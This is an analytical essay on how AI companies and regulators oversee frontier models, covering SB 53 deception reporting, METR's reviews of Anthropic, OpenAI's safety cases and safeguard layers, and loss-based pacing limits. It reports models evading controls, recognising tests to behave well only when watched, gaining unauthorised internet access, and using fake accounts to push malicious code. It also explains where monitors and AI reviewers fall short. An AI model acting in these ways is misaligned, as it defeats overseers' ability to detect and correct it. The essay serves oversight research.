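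Neither state requires anyone to be able to explain a model, but both rely on companies to notice what their models do. In California, a company must report when a model deceives it to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The company has 15 days from when it discovers the deception, so one that is bad at detecting deception will have less to report. SB 53 also covers risks from models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's framework for complying with the Californian and European rules includes such models in some cases, because they might circumvent oversight.

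According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, and 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's own framework commits it to regular reports on the dangers of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The argument for the rating has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have concealed strong abilities from testers and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. The eight don't include a claim that anyone can explain what the weights compute. One limitation Anthropic lists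 is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

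A company needs little understanding of a model's internals to argue that the model is safe because its abilities are limited. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic attack, it won't cause one, whatever it is trying to do. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and companies will then have to rely on their safeguards and their evidence of alignment, both of which Jurkovic and colleagues doubted.

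METR has reached similar verdicts on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's February report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was convinced by other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

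An evaluator's access limits how much these verdicts can show. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in mid-October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. In its November assessments, METR could also say whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had redacted.

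Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, 2026). She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with their judgements. Publication would also help people tell good evaluators from ones that are friendly to the companies, whereas a regulator that receives only a verdict of "low risk" has to trust whoever reached it.

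### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has set itself a stricter standard for safety arguments but hasn't met it yet. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because models can develop new and complex behaviour each time they become more capable.

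An aircraft's safety case can build on what engineers know about each part. For example, they can test how much load a bolt takes before it breaks, then use the result in a calculation for the whole wing. Nobody can yet do this with the features of a language model, so a model's safety case has to rely more on tests of the whole system and on barriers around it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves to the next one. While a model is in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains models without live internet access, behind several barriers that its strongest models keep trying to break through.

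Next, staff use the model for ordinary work. It can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation protects much less. OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, on software that blocks dangerous actions, and on monitoring. After public release, the model has far more users, some of whom will try to make it do harm, and OpenAI also investigates misuse. An internal safety group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

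OpenAI therefore needs to understand a model better as the model gains access to more things. Engineers can keep a model in a sealed environment without knowing what it is trying to do, provided they understand the environment, which people designed. Once the model can edit the company's code, they need good evidence of how it will behave.

### Looking inside the model

Scholars and companies disagree about whether behaviour alone can provide that evidence. Some hold that people must understand a model's internals before they can trust it. A model that has the aims its makers intended and one that recognises the tests may give the same answers in every test, but a difference in their activations might distinguish them. Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 reflects this hope.

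Critics of this position can point out that useful oversight already happens with very little interpretability. A sealed environment protects people from both models. In the auditing games with Llama, simple prompting found more planted flaws than the tools that used activations. If approval required a full explanation, nobody might ever be able to approve a large model, because the explanation could be too long to read.

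The position is more convincing if it requires answers to specific questions about a model's internals. The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, needed only one direction in its activations to find misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

### Testing models like medicines

Another position is that careful tests and several layers of safeguards are enough. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Aspirin had been on sale for over 70 years when John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Regulators approve drugs because controlled trials show that they work and are acceptably safe, and they don't require a known mechanism.

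For AI, the trials would be tests of behaviour, and safeguards would limit the damage from anything the tests missed. OpenAI uses four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, software that blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If each stopped nine out of ten harmful actions and they failed independently, one harmful action in 10,000 would get through all four. But failures often have a common cause. If 1% of harmful actions exploited a weakness that all four layers shared, at least one in 100 would get through. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, which should make a shared weakness less likely.

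The comparison with medicines has a serious weakness, because a pill can't tell whether it is in a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction q of ordinary cases, and testers see no misbehaviour in n independent tests. They can then be about 95% confident that q is below 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests suggest a rate below 0.1%. Now suppose the model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide any information, and the limit becomes

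q < 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the same 3,000 clean results show only that q is below 1%. If it recognises all of them, they show nothing about q. The testers usually don't know r, so they can't tell which limit applies.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. Drug trials don't raise this question, because a drug can't recognise that it is being tested.

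Medical researchers face a similar problem with patients, who may feel better because they know they are taking a drug, so they give some patients a placebo and don't tell anyone who has which. The auditors of Sonnet 4.5 tried something comparable when they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which required access to its activations. Developers can also make tests look more like real work. OpenAI replays records of its staff's coding sessions to see how a new model would act in them. This should work well for common kinds of misbehaviour, but the records may contain few opportunities for the rare and serious kinds.

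Regulators also watch for harm after they approve a drug, and can withdraw it if too many patients have bad reactions. Companies can likewise monitor a released model and withdraw it. This is a reasonable way to handle faults that do a little damage each time, such as flattery, but a poor way to handle an action that could be catastrophic the first time a model takes it.

### Using AI to oversee AI

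Even people who favour tests and monitoring need help reading the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to review them.

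The best argument for having AI help people oversee AI is that without it, people would leave nearly all the transcripts unread. Anthropic's search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents was a small check on the method, because missing them would have shown that the search was inadequate.

An earlier search had been less thorough. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to look for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The agents found about 141,000, which contained three incidents, but missed another set. Staff found that set in August while collecting material requested by METR, an outside organization, and it contained a fourth incident.

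Models that review transcripts can also make errors of judgement, as METR found in the Hugging Face investigation, and may share the faults of the models they review. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the report's argument. The review may find real mistakes, but if Claude were misaligned in a way nobody had noticed, its approval would be very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

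People can check an AI reviewer by rereading a sample of its work. If they reread 300 transcripts that Claude had cleared and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that it had missed something in fewer than 1% of all the transcripts it cleared. But 1% of 9.2 million transcripts is 92,000. Sampling can therefore show that a reviewer is generally competent, but it can't rule out that the reviewer missed a few serious cases. Using different companies' models and planting known cases would help, but people would still have to decide what the reviewers should look for.

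### Waiting for understanding

If AI reviewers are imperfect and tests are getting harder to trust, companies could hold back more capable models until oversight improves. METR's main reason for thinking Anthropic's models are safe is currently that their abilities are limited, and a pause would keep those limits in place. It would also give researchers time to find better ways to read models' internals and records. OpenAI showed that short pauses are possible when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October to investigate how its agent had reached the internet.

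Bengio and colleagues write that timing is difficult because governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may already have been harmed. A company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful competitor, so the proposals usually involve limits that several companies share.

In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is another way of expressing L, the loss that pretraining reduces:

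perplexity = e^L

A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.46, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.8, the perplexity falls to about 2.23. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of its models' losses, measured on internal company code that the models hadn't seen.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This would turn the principle that capability should wait for understanding into a rule that a company could follow or break.

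Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss is an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's figures in reply. But he has three objections to using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it measures them before reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and use tools. Companies could also game it easily, for instance by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and moving the rest of the work into later stages. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't measure.

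OpenAI's figures support his first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little in loss. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and most of the improvement came after pretraining. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models as nearly the same.

Mowshowitz adds that companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225, the loss per token is 0.9 for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.125 for one that splits it into 200. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data. Mowshowitz still thinks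 the scores are useful because they show how fast each company is progressing, even if they can't be compared between companies.

Pachocki can answer some of these objections by pointing out that the limits would include other measurements. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track in many schemes for pacing AI. The proposed limits would also have an advantage over a limit on computing power, because companies keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, and loss reflects those gains.

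A harder problem is deciding when people understand a model well enough to build a more capable one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't specified the threshold or how a company would pass. Companies could require staff to find planted flaws or predict a model's behaviour in new situations. But staff who found the planted flaws could still miss ones that arose naturally, and the prediction test would be hard to trust if the model could detect that it was being tested. Even a perfect version of perplexity wouldn't measure how well companies understand their models, because perplexity measures only capability.
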